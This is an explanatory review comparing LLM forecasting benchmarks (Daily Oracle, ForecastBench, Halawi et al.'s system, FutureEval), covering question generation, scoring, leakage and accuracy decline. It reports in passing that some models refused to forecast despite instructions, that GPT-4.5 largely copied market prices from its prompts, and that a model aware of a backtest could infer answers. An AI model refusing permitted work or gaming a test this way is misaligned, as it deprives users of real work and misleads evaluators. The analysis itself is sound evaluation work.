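# Daily Oracle compared with ForecastBench and other tests of LLM forecasting

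## What is Daily Oracle, and what did it find?

Daily Oracle tests how well large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) predict the news. It comes from Mengye Ren's Agentic Learning AI Lab at New York University. Every day, an automatic pipeline turns fresh news articles into questions worded as if the outcome were still unknown. The researchers then measure how a model's accuracy changes as the questions get further from the period its training data covers.

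Daily Oracle responds to two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, the fixed question sets on which developers compare models. Published questions and answers often end up in the training data of later models (contamination), so a high score may reflect only memory. A fixed set also doesn't track performance over time, so it cannot show whether a model gets worse as the world changes. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) proposed solving both problems with a steady supply of new questions, and wrote that a benchmark about tomorrow's news "will never be out of date by construction".

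A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. A question's resolution date is the day its answer becomes known. A question that resolves before the cutoff tests the model's recall, while one that resolves afterwards requires a prediction. Temporal generalization is the ability to maintain performance on material from after the cutoff.

In live evaluation, testers collect forecasts before the outcome exists and score them later, which is slow but hard to cheat. In backtesting, they use questions whose answers they already know and rely on the model not knowing them. Backtesting is quick but vulnerable to temporal leakage, where later information reaches the forecaster. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained a model on prediction-market questions, identifies the training data and the prompt as two routes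 for leakage. For instance, a search tool that misdates an article can put news from after the forecast date into the prompt. The choice of questions is a third route. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for reusing past events as forecasting questions, acknowledges that a little undetected leakage may remain, because outsiders cannot fully observe what a deployed model trained on.

Daily Oracle's pipeline generates each question from an article that contains the answer, so the benchmark is a backtest even on the day a question appears. ForecastBench collects forecasts live.

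Many forecasting tests ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. A 70% forecast of something that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. Daily Oracle instead asks a model for a single answer and measures accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, so a lucky guess counts as much as a confident and correct forecast.

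### From article to question

Daily Oracle takes its articles from Common Crawl News, a public archive of news pages, and uses only five mainstream American outlets (CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR). To stay within budget, it selects six articles a day. Three are chosen at random. To choose the other three, the pipeline groups the day's articles by vocabulary, discards groups whose articles have little in common, and takes one article from each of the three largest remaining groups, assuming that the largest groups cover the biggest stories.

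An LLM carries out each of the next four steps. Dai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for the first and fourth, and the stronger GPT-4 for the second and third.

1. GPT-3.5 summarises the article and extracts one key point, an event that was new on the day of publication. An article without one (an opinion piece, an advertisement) drops out. This step is what lets the publication date stand in for the resolution date.
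2. GPT-4 writes four questions, under instructions to imagine that it is quizzing people from a week or a month ago. Two are true/false questions beginning with "Will", the first with the answer yes and the second with the answer no. The other two begin with phrases like "Who will" or "How much will" and become multiple-choice questions. Every question needs a date and must not contain anything that became known only with the article. The prompt warns, for example, against asking whether North Korea will "continue" sending balloons over the border, since the word reveals that the balloons have started.
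3. GPT-4 invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question, which should be plausible and yet unambiguously false.
4. GPT-3.5 grades every question from 0 to 2 on seven principles: the answer is correct; nobody could have answered with certainty before publication; the question leaks no later information; question and answer rest on objective facts; there is a clear time element; the public has some interest in the matter; and the answer is not obvious.

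A question is kept only if it scores at least 13 of the 14 points. It can lose only one point in total, so a zero on any principle rules it out. This threshold looks strict, but the grader is itself a language model, and the weaker of the two models used.

Daily Oracle generates at most 24 questions a day, four from each of six articles, and about 17 of them reach the dataset. The final version of the paper analyses 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

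In one of the paper's examples, set in May 2024, Minnesota was about to regulate pay for rideshare drivers, and the question was how Uber and Lyft would respond if the rules became law. The correct answer was that they would plan to leave the market. The invented wrong answers were that they would adjust prices, work out a different service model, or cut back service.

### Three settings, eight models

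Dai and colleagues tested models in three settings. In the closed-book setting, the model gets only the question and must rely on its training. In the open-book setting, it also gets older news articles. In the gold-article setting, it gets the article from which the pipeline generated the question. This setting tests reading comprehension rather than forecasting, and checks that the questions can be answered.

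Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, answered the Minnesota question in all three settings. It wrongly answered closed-book that the companies would reduce service. It answered correctly when given five articles from before March 2024, including a report that Uber had threatened to leave the state over an earlier bill, and when given the gold article.

The eight models all date from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The prompt instructed them to reply with only an option, which left no room for written reasoning before the answer.

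### The closed-book decline

Averaged over the eight models, true/false accuracy fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, about what random guessing would achieve. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 58.30% to 51.69%; random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

The headline figures for these declines, 21.55% and 11.33%, are relative. True/false accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, a loss of 13.94 percentage points, or 21.55% of the starting value. Multiple-choice accuracy fell 6.61 points, or roughly 11.3% of its starting value of 58.30%. The plain-language summary of *Are LLMs Prescient?* on the conference website gives "about 22%" and 11% with no indication that they are relative, so a reader could well think true/false accuracy had dropped by 22 points.

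Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but its average accuracy on true/false questions still fell from 81.21% in 2020 to 66.25% in the first nine months of 2024. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the eight models, fell only slightly, from 58.71% to 55.87%, but it started not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Refusals complicate the true/false result. The prompt forbade the models to say that they cannot predict the future, but some did anyway, and Dai and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B refused more often on more recent questions. Mixtral's average true/false accuracy fell to 36.29% in 2024, well below chance, and a model that always answered would be unlikely to score that low. Between 2020 and 2024, average true/false accuracy fell by about 11 points across all eight models, and by just under 9 across the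 six that remain when these two are excluded. Most of the decline therefore remains without them, but part of the headline figure reflects more frequent refusals. The scoring rule is defensible, since a forecaster who declines to forecast is not much use, but it counts refusals and wrong forecasts as the same kind of failure.

### Does the decline steepen at the cutoff?

If the models fail because they lack recent knowledge, their accuracy should fall slowly before their knowledge cutoff and quickly after it. Dai and colleagues report roughly this pattern. The following yearly rates of change, from their November 2024 preprint, allow a check for the five models with a known cutoff.

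| Model | Knowledge cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −11.97% | −6.26% | −12.82% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
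| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −5.28% | −4.46% | −2.33% |

The decline is steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons, and the final version of the paper has the same split. The most extreme case, which the paper highlights, is GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In the final version, its decline is 4.23% a year before the cutoff and 18.54% a year after it. On true/false questions, which the pipeline made from the same articles, GPT-4's decline slowed after the cutoff.

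Six out of ten is weak support for a general rule, and some of the ten rest on very little data. Gemma's cutoff left two months of later questions in the preprint and five in the final version. The paper says that the period after the cutoffs was too short for a thorough analysis. Both columns may also leave out a sudden drop at the cutoff itself. According to the table, GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed on either side of its cutoff, yet the preprint puts its average change over all months at −4.25% a year. An overall average should lie between the averages of its two parts, so the figures evidently do not cover the same comparisons. GPT-3.5's yearly averages look like such a drop, falling from 50.36% in 2021 to 44.43% in 2022.

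As further evidence, Dai and colleagues fitted a trend line to the first ten months of multiple-choice accuracy, then added one month at a time, and found that the slope was steeper after each model's cutoff than in the months just before. But all eight models began to decline faster around September 2021, regardless of their cutoffs, and adding more months of a general decline would steepen the line anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's slope turned negative in the summer of 2022, almost two years before its cutoff. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contains more text from before late 2021 than from after it, partly because many websites began to block the crawlers that gather such data after ChatGPT appeared. If so, the amount of training text falls off well before a model's stated cutoff, and there is little reason to expect a sharp change in accuracy at the cutoff itself.

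### What articles repair and what they do not

Retrieval is the usual remedy for missing knowledge. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In its open-book setting, Daily Oracle used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and gave the model the top five articles, each cut to 512 words. The search covered articles dated from January 2019 up to the day before the question's resolution date or a fixed retrieval cutoff, whichever came first. Daily Oracle varied the fixed cutoff to measure how much recent news helps.

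Retrieval helped some models. Mixtral's true/false accuracy rose as the date limit on articles moved closer to the resolution date, and dropped again soon after most of the fixed cutoffs, when there were no new articles to retrieve. Llama-3-8B gained from articles newer than its training data, but with older ones it sometimes did worse than with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieval than without. The paper suggests that it may have already known the events well, so the articles added little. Five keyword matches from five outlets also provide little information, and a strong model may be better off ignoring them. Either way, the result is better evidence about this retriever than about retrieval in general. Accuracy still fell over the years with every model and every limit.

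When given the gold article, which contains the answer, most models scored around 90%, though GPT-3.5 did much worse. The high scores are good evidence that the questions are answerable. Most of these models still became less accurate over time, which is surprising because there is no obvious reason for a reading test on a 2024 article to be harder than one on a 2020 article.

Dai and colleagues explain this by dividing the overall decline into two parts. The first comes from missing knowledge of events, which articles can supply. The second comes from outdated internal representations. The names, phrases and associations that the model absorbed in training fit newer text less and less well, so the model interprets that text less reliably. Because the gold article removes the first part, they attribute the remaining decline to the second and conclude that models need continued pretraining,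 which is further training on recent text. This argument by elimination works only if the questions stayed equally hard and equally well made for five years.

### Why the multiple-choice decline halved

There is some reason to doubt that they did. The work first appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop (Dai and colleagues) and in a November 2024 preprint. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) published the final version in July 2025 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The results for true/false questions are nearly the same in the preprint and the final version, but the results for multiple-choice questions differ greatly.

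| | Preprint, to September 2024 | ICML version, to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 64.68% to 51.65% (−20.14%) | 64.68% to 50.74% (−21.55%) |
| Multiple-choice | 58.30% to 44.74% (−23.26%) | 58.30% to 51.69% (−11.33%) |

Adding three months of questions raised multiple-choice accuracy at the end of the period by seven points and halved the decline. The models were the same and could not have learned more about late 2024. A likely reason is a change in how the questions were written. According to a footnote in the ICML version, the authors used different LLMs to write them from October 2024, the first of the added months. They do not connect this change with the smaller decline, but the timing fits. If the new LLMs wrote wrong options that were easier to rule out, accuracy would rise without any improvement in forecasting.

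Up to September 2024, the dataset held more true/false than multiple-choice questions, 16,082 against 13,906. If those questions carried over unchanged, the last three months added 701 true/false and 821 multiple-choice questions, which is further evidence that the new arrangement changed the mix of questions the pipeline produced.

The measure is also a problem because it compares the start of the period with its end, so the result depends heavily on where the end falls. Yearly averages are steadier. In the preprint, the eight models' average accuracy fell from 64.4% in 2020 to 53.2% in 2024 on true/false questions, and from 57.6% to 47.7% on multiple-choice questions. Both are relative declines of about 17%, which is probably a fairer summary of the period up to September 2024 than any of the four headline numbers.

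### Newer models

The lab still presents Daily Oracle as a daily benchmark, and visitors to Dai and colleagues' project page can browse its questions by day. But the analysis described there stops at December 2024, and the page lists no models beyond the original eight.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran Daily Oracle on six newer, small open models, with between one and eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger ones did worse after their cutoffs, as expected. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 64% on true/false questions and from 55% to 49% on multiple-choice. Two of the smallest improved on multiple-choice questions after their cutoffs, Gemma-3-1B from 38% to 44% and OLMo-2-1B from 37% to 43%. This is probably because the later questions are easier, not because such small models can predict the events of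 2025. For Gemma, whose cutoff is August 2024, most of the later questions come from the new question writers.

In the same study, Öncel and colleagues tested the remedy that Dai and colleagues recommend. They continued training all six models on educational web pages from after their cutoffs, and five of the six then did better on questions from after the cutoff. OLMo-2-7B gained the most. Its true/false score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight, rose from 0.50 to 0.62 on the later questions. It also rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on the earlier ones, probably because many of the supposedly new pages were old pages that the crawler had revisited. The gap between old and new questions shrank from 0.11 to 0.07.

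So continued pretraining helps, at least with small models. It is harder to tell whether it helps for the reason Dai and colleagues give, because closed-book tests like these can't distinguish a model that has learned new facts from one with fresher representations. Across all the training runs, the models also lost about six previously correct answers for every ten they gained.

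## How does ForecastBench differ, and what has it found?

Daily Oracle compares a model's accuracy in different periods. ForecastBench, a live evaluation run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares different forecasters, including people, with one another.

### How a round works

The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). Users there have already bet on the outcome or submitted forecasts, so each question comes with a crowd probability. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from public data series on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and facts recorded on Wikipedia. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives examples of both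 types from one round. A market question was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its 30-day average for the previous year.

Every answer is a probability. A market question takes one forecast, while a dataset question takes up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. According to *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the institute draws up the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI teams receive them only 24 hours before the deadline, so they have little chance to game the test.

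Each market question has a freeze value, which is the crowd's probability on the day the institute draws up the question set. ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models that have no tools and do not see the freeze value. The tournament leaderboard is open to outside teams, who get the freeze value and may use anything else they like, including web search and combinations of models.

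### Where it parts from Daily Oracle

Because ForecastBench is a live evaluation, the answers aren't available before the deadline, so entrants can search the whole web until then without date limits. But live evaluation takes longer. A new system waits 50 days before it appears on the main leaderboards, and the ten-year questions from 2024 will not resolve until 2034, whereas Daily Oracle can test a new model on five years of questions at once.

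ForecastBench also scores forecasts differently, using the Brier score instead of accuracy. In March 2026 the institute began to publish a rescaled version, the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Higher is better, and always predicting 50% scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows how far accuracy and the Brier Index can diverge. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't would be right every time by Daily Oracle's measure, but would have a Brier Index of only 51.

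ForecastBench has two human baselines, one from the general public and one from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Daily Oracle has no human forecasts, so it is unknown whether a well-informed person would have done better than the models. Such forecasts would be hard to collect for a backtest, since people already know much of the news from 2021.

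ForecastBench is much less suited than Daily Oracle to measuring how a model's forecasting changes as the model ages. It ranks forecasters who answered different questions at different times, so it is designed to remove differences between rounds, and ageing is a source of error in that comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis of the benchmark's published data and code, reports that the institute drops models from its estimates of question difficulty once they are more than a year past their cutoff.

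Dai and colleagues object that ForecastBench depends on people posting questions and maintaining datasets, whereas Daily Oracle needs only the news. That is true, and a platform could close or a data series could end. But Daily Oracle depends on news outlets and on the archive that collects their pages, so the difference is one of degree. Dai and colleagues also list 1,000 questions for ForecastBench and 31,510 for Daily Oracle, but this compares a single round with five years of accumulated questions.

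### From a clear human lead to a near-tie

For the first human comparison, in July 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, gave each person 20 questions from a set of 200, and scored each group's median forecast. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to the freeze values, about level with the public. The best model score without them was 0.136. Adding retrieved news articles to the prompts did not help.

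The models did worst on pairs of questions. The original rounds also asked for the probability of each combination of two outcomes, such as a record high for the stock market without a recession. When Karger and colleagues included these pairs, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model 0.130. The human forecasts for the pairs came from treating the two events as independent, which if anything understates how well people could do. Rounds now have 500 questions instead of 1,000 and evidently no longer include pairs.

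By October 2025 the public had fallen from second place to 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score had changed because the institute had begun to adjust for the difficulty of questions. Early in 2026 two outside entries, from xAI and the forecasting company Cassi AI, tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. In March Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that LLMs would match the superforecasters in May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

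Parity likely came sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Roughly, if that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14, all well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

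A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because small samples often produce one even when a real difference exists. By Dominus's count, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved. The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, that the statistical comparison between them and current systems grows less reliable with time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also says that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

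The institute also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but appears not to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, the blogger Scott Alexander still cited the July report in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) as evidence that AI forecasters match the best human forecasters.

### Comparing new systems with old human forecasts

Current systems have answered none of the questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, makes this its main complaint, arguing that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes much of the point in its own caveats.

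The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. On dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. Language models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare old questions with new ones, but each link between rounds adds some uncertainty.

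The market adjustment would be unfair if the superforecasters happened to get more of the kinds of question on which it is easier to beat the market. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market's forecast is uncertain, but that correcting for the mix of questions only moved the superforecasters' result from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

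Published scores still can't be compared across months. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI entrant at 75.8. By August the superforecasters' published figure had dropped to 75.6, though their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. It fell because the index adds back the average difficulty of all market questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder. This doesn't affect the rankings on a given day.

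Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, even though research shows that they do better in teams. This is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues moved them into a group stage about halfway through the nine-day exercise, where they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Still, each question got only about eight forecasts, and Good Judgment says that even its most basic jobs use 16 or more forecasters and let them update their forecasts. So the superforecasters' 2024 results were probably not the best they can do. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd favours the humans, since the median usually beats most individuals in the crowd. This applies less to systems like Cassi's, which combine several models.

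Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters surveyed by the institute expected an AI system to pass the human mark eventually by chance, because so many are tested. The top entry in a large field is probably somewhat lucky, but luck is a less convincing explanation for several teams coming close at once. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which used fresh human forecasts, also found a near-tie, with professional forecasters at Metaculus finishing slightly ahead of the best bots (p = 0.935).

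### Are the questions too narrow?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticises ForecastBench's choice of questions. In its table of those questions by source, 3,220 of 6,402 come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. But these figures are for the whole question bank. For each round, Karger and colleagues draw equally from each source, so ACLED should supply closer to a tenth of the questions than half.

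The complaint about templates is harder to answer. Paleka and colleagues point out that the dataset questions follow a few templates and resemble ordinary time-series prediction, which a statistical model might handle without understanding language. The institute accepts that such questions may favour LLMs, which can look up a lot of data and calculate how often something has happened before. Developers have also had two years to study the templates, an advantage the 2024 superforecasters lacked.

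Market questions are meant to test judgment about one-off events, which is why the institute emphasized Cassi's lead on them. Good Judgment replies that some are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is fair, but the market questions also include one-off political and military ones.

All ForecastBench questions have yes/no answers, which leaves out much of what people want from forecasters. The institute plans to add questions about ranges of values. Its researchers also told Alexander that AI systems probably still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. In the institute's tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The July result therefore supports parity on the kinds of question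 ForecastBench contains, but is weak evidence about other kinds.

On leakage, at least, Paleka and colleagues are complimentary. They find fewer obvious problems in ForecastBench than in the other tests they examined.

### Copying the market price

Prediction markets are usually accurate, so a model that copies the freeze value in its prompt will look accurate too. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found GPT-4.5 doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. This copying helps explain why GPT-4.5 led the other models on market questions even though several were newer.

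Later systems use the market price more deliberately. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes Cassi's system, which made its own forecast and then compared it with the market price. If the two differed a lot, a language model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. The version with this step scored nearly 0.01 Brier points better than the version without it, which is more than half the gap that then separated it from the superforecasters.

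Good Judgment complained that the July report did not mention copying. In August, Dominus measured how much the market price helps, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The freeze value, submitted unchanged | 70.93 |
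| Superforecasters (median forecast, 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's top system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models did barely better than a forecaster who always says 50% when they weren't given the price. Giving them the price improved their scores by more than 16 points, but on average they would have scored higher still by submitting the price unchanged.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many tests, a few entries would seem to beat the market by chance, and once Dominus corrected for this, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested on their own. Dominus considers these separate tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the comparison, but it is weaker for Cassi,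 which the institute singled out for its place on the same leaderboard, based largely on the same forecasts.

The superforecasters also had the freeze values, and some used them. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. So the price didn't give the models an advantage that the superforecasters lacked, and parity on these questions means that both groups did about equally well when they could see the price. Dominus points out that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market, and that the institute had already disclosed the effects behind the analysis.

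Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its written reasoning for one of the meetings, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its score therefore gives little idea of how it would do on a question that nobody has bet on, though such a system is useful wherever a market exists. ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard comes closer to testing this because it withholds the market price, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

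## What do Halawi et al.'s system and prediction-market tests add?

Daily Oracle is a test, whereas Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a forecaster, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their system searches the news, reasons about what it finds and returns a probability. To train and score it, they collected tens of thousands of questions from five platforms where people forecast or bet on events: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Dai and colleagues later tested language models on the same collection to see whether accuracy declines as it does on Daily Oracle.

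### How the system works

The questions had already resolved, so the system forecast them as if from past dates. Halawi and colleagues used up to five such dates per question, spread between its opening and its scheduled close. They did not use the actual resolution date to choose these dates, because that would have hinted at the answer. For example, a question about whether a rocket will lift off before May resolves early only if the answer is yes.

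For each date, a language model writes search queries, some from the question itself and others from sub-questions, so a question about an election also leads to searches on campaign money and the economy. NewsCatcher and Google News return articles published between the question's opening and the simulated date. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops those with low ratings. GPT-3.5 then summarises the rest, and the 15 most relevant summaries go into the forecasting prompt.

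Two versions of GPT-4 make three forecasts each. The standard version uses three different prompts. With the best one, it restates the question, argues for and against, weighs the arguments, and then checks the result for overconfidence and against how often similar things have happened. The researchers fine-tuned the other version, training it further on chosen examples. They generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning with forecasts on older questions and kept 13,253 whose forecasts were more accurate than the crowd's but within 15 percentage points of it, because training on forecasts further from the crowd's might have made the model overconfident. They also averaged each of these forecasts with the crowd's before training on the 6,000 most recent, so the model learned partly to imitate the crowd. The system's final answer is a trimmed mean of the six forecasts, an average that gives less weight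 to extreme values.

Halawi et al.'s system had a Brier score of 0.179 on 914 test questions, all opened after 1 June 2023. The crowd (each platform's combined forecast at the same date) scored 0.149, and GPT-4 with neither news nor fine-tuning scored 0.208. The system therefore closed about half the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. That was a notable result in February 2024, but the models behind it are long out of date.

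The system did beat the crowd on selected parts of the test. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system was barely ahead, at 0.238 to the crowd's 0.240. Its lead was clearer, at 0.240 to 0.247, when the forecast was also made early and the search had found at least five relevant articles. Those conditions together covered 22% of all forecasts. Both selections require seeing the crowd's forecast first. The system did worse when the crowd was confident, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's safety training made it hedge.

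### Why the retrieval results do not conflict

Most of the system's improvement came from retrieval. It scored 0.206 without news or fine-tuning, 0.186 with news, and 0.179 with both. On Daily Oracle, by contrast, retrieval helped some models, hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and never removed the decline.

Part of the difference lies in the search. Daily Oracle's BM25 search gives the model the five articles that best match the keywords, even if they are irrelevant. Halawi and colleagues filtered out weak matches because they worried that irrelevant articles would mislead the model. Dai and colleagues suspect that such articles misled Claude.

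Halawi and colleagues tested whether news lowers the average error on questions from a period of about eight months, while Dai and colleagues tested whether it stops accuracy from falling over five years. Good articles could raise accuracy in every year without stopping the decline, and Mixtral's results on Daily Oracle look much like this. Better search might slow the decline somewhat but probably wouldn't stop it, since most models' accuracy fell even when they were given the article that contained the answer.

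One advantage of BM25 in a backtest is that it ranks pages by simple word matching, so later events don't bias the ranking. Paleka and colleagues show that search engines can leak later knowledge even with a date limit, because pages change without a new date and today's ranking reflects what turned out to matter. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of 2021. Halawi et al.'s system used Google News, which exposed it to this problem, though nobody has measured how much its score benefited.

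Some of its questions also gave away the answer. The test set contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but some had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A tester in early 2024 could know the answer to that question only if the war had already begun, so a model that realises it is in a backtest can deduce "yes" without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. The effect on the overall result is probably small, since even if the system had scored perfectly on all of those, its Brier score on the rest would have been about 0.186.

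### Does the decline appear in questions that people wrote?

The collection is well suited to checking for the decline seen on Daily Oracle, since people wrote the questions before the outcomes were known. Dai and colleagues counted 50,343 raw questions in it, slightly more than the 48,754 that Halawi and colleagues report. Only 5,516 remained after the original filtering. In a random sample of 50 raw questions, Dai and colleagues judged 28% to be well defined. The rest had no clear time frame ("Will Jamaica beat Mexico?"), concerned the writer's private life, or had no definite answer. Before October 2022, the collection averaged only 40 raw questions a month, or 26 after filtering.

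They then tested models without retrieval on the yes/no questions from January 2020 onward, after balancing the number of yes and no answers. This left 12,438 raw questions and 3,232 filtered ones. Accuracy swung widely over time, with no clear trend in either set.

A second comparison is FreshBench, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* They built it from questions on Good Judgment Open, many of which ask for a range, such as where the president's approval rating will stand on a given day. Dai and colleagues describe its results as large fluctuations soon after a model's release, while Zhu and colleagues report a significant decline. The figures support both descriptions. The November 2023 version of GPT-4, which Halawi and colleagues and Dai and colleagues also used, averaged 66% on questions from before its release. Its score then dropped sharply and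 fluctuated, at 45%, 39%, 36%, 47% and 43% in the next five two-month periods.

Dai and colleagues conclude, with good reason, that platform questions are too noisy to show the decline. With 26 questions in a month, chance alone typically moves accuracy by about ten percentage points. The mix of topics and platforms also changed over the years, with more sports questions later on, so a rise or fall in accuracy may only reflect changes in who was asking and what they asked.

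But noise doesn't fully explain the unclear trend, which remained after filtering removed most of the bad questions. Even the early years, which have few questions, should have enough left after filtering to keep the chance error in a yearly average to about three points. In the final version of the Daily Oracle paper, the models' average true/false accuracy fell by about 12 points between 2020 and 2024. A fall that large should be visible in yearly averages unless the change in topics hid it. Preferring a set of questions because it gives a clear trend is also somewhat circular when the trend's existence is in doubt.

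The smooth decline may therefore depend partly on the kind of question in Daily Oracle. Its pipeline often generates questions about small details of a day's news, which a model can answer only if its training data covered that day extensively. Questions that attract many forecasters tend to concern prominent events, and a model may answer these well right up to its cutoff. If so, the same model's accuracy would decline gradually on Daily Oracle and drop more abruptly on FreshBench. The wording of questions generated from news can also give away answers, and how much it gives away may change over five years.

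It would be easy to draw 26 Daily Oracle questions a month at random and check whether the decline still appears, which would help separate the two explanations. If it does, the small number of platform questions can't be the main reason for the missing trend. FreshBench makes it likely that accuracy falls on questions from after a model's release, whoever writes them, but only Daily Oracle provides evidence that it falls smoothly.

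### Live contests against professionals

Live tests avoid both search leakage and questions whose answers can be inferred from the fact that they have resolved. Metaculus runs one called FutureEval, in which automated forecasters (bots) compete with one another and with ten professionals chosen for their record on the site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. These included numerical and multiple-choice questions as well as yes/no ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

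For the main comparison, Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, and combines their forecasts. On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie. If the bot team gave the outcome 50% and the professionals gave it 60%, the score is about −18.

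| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
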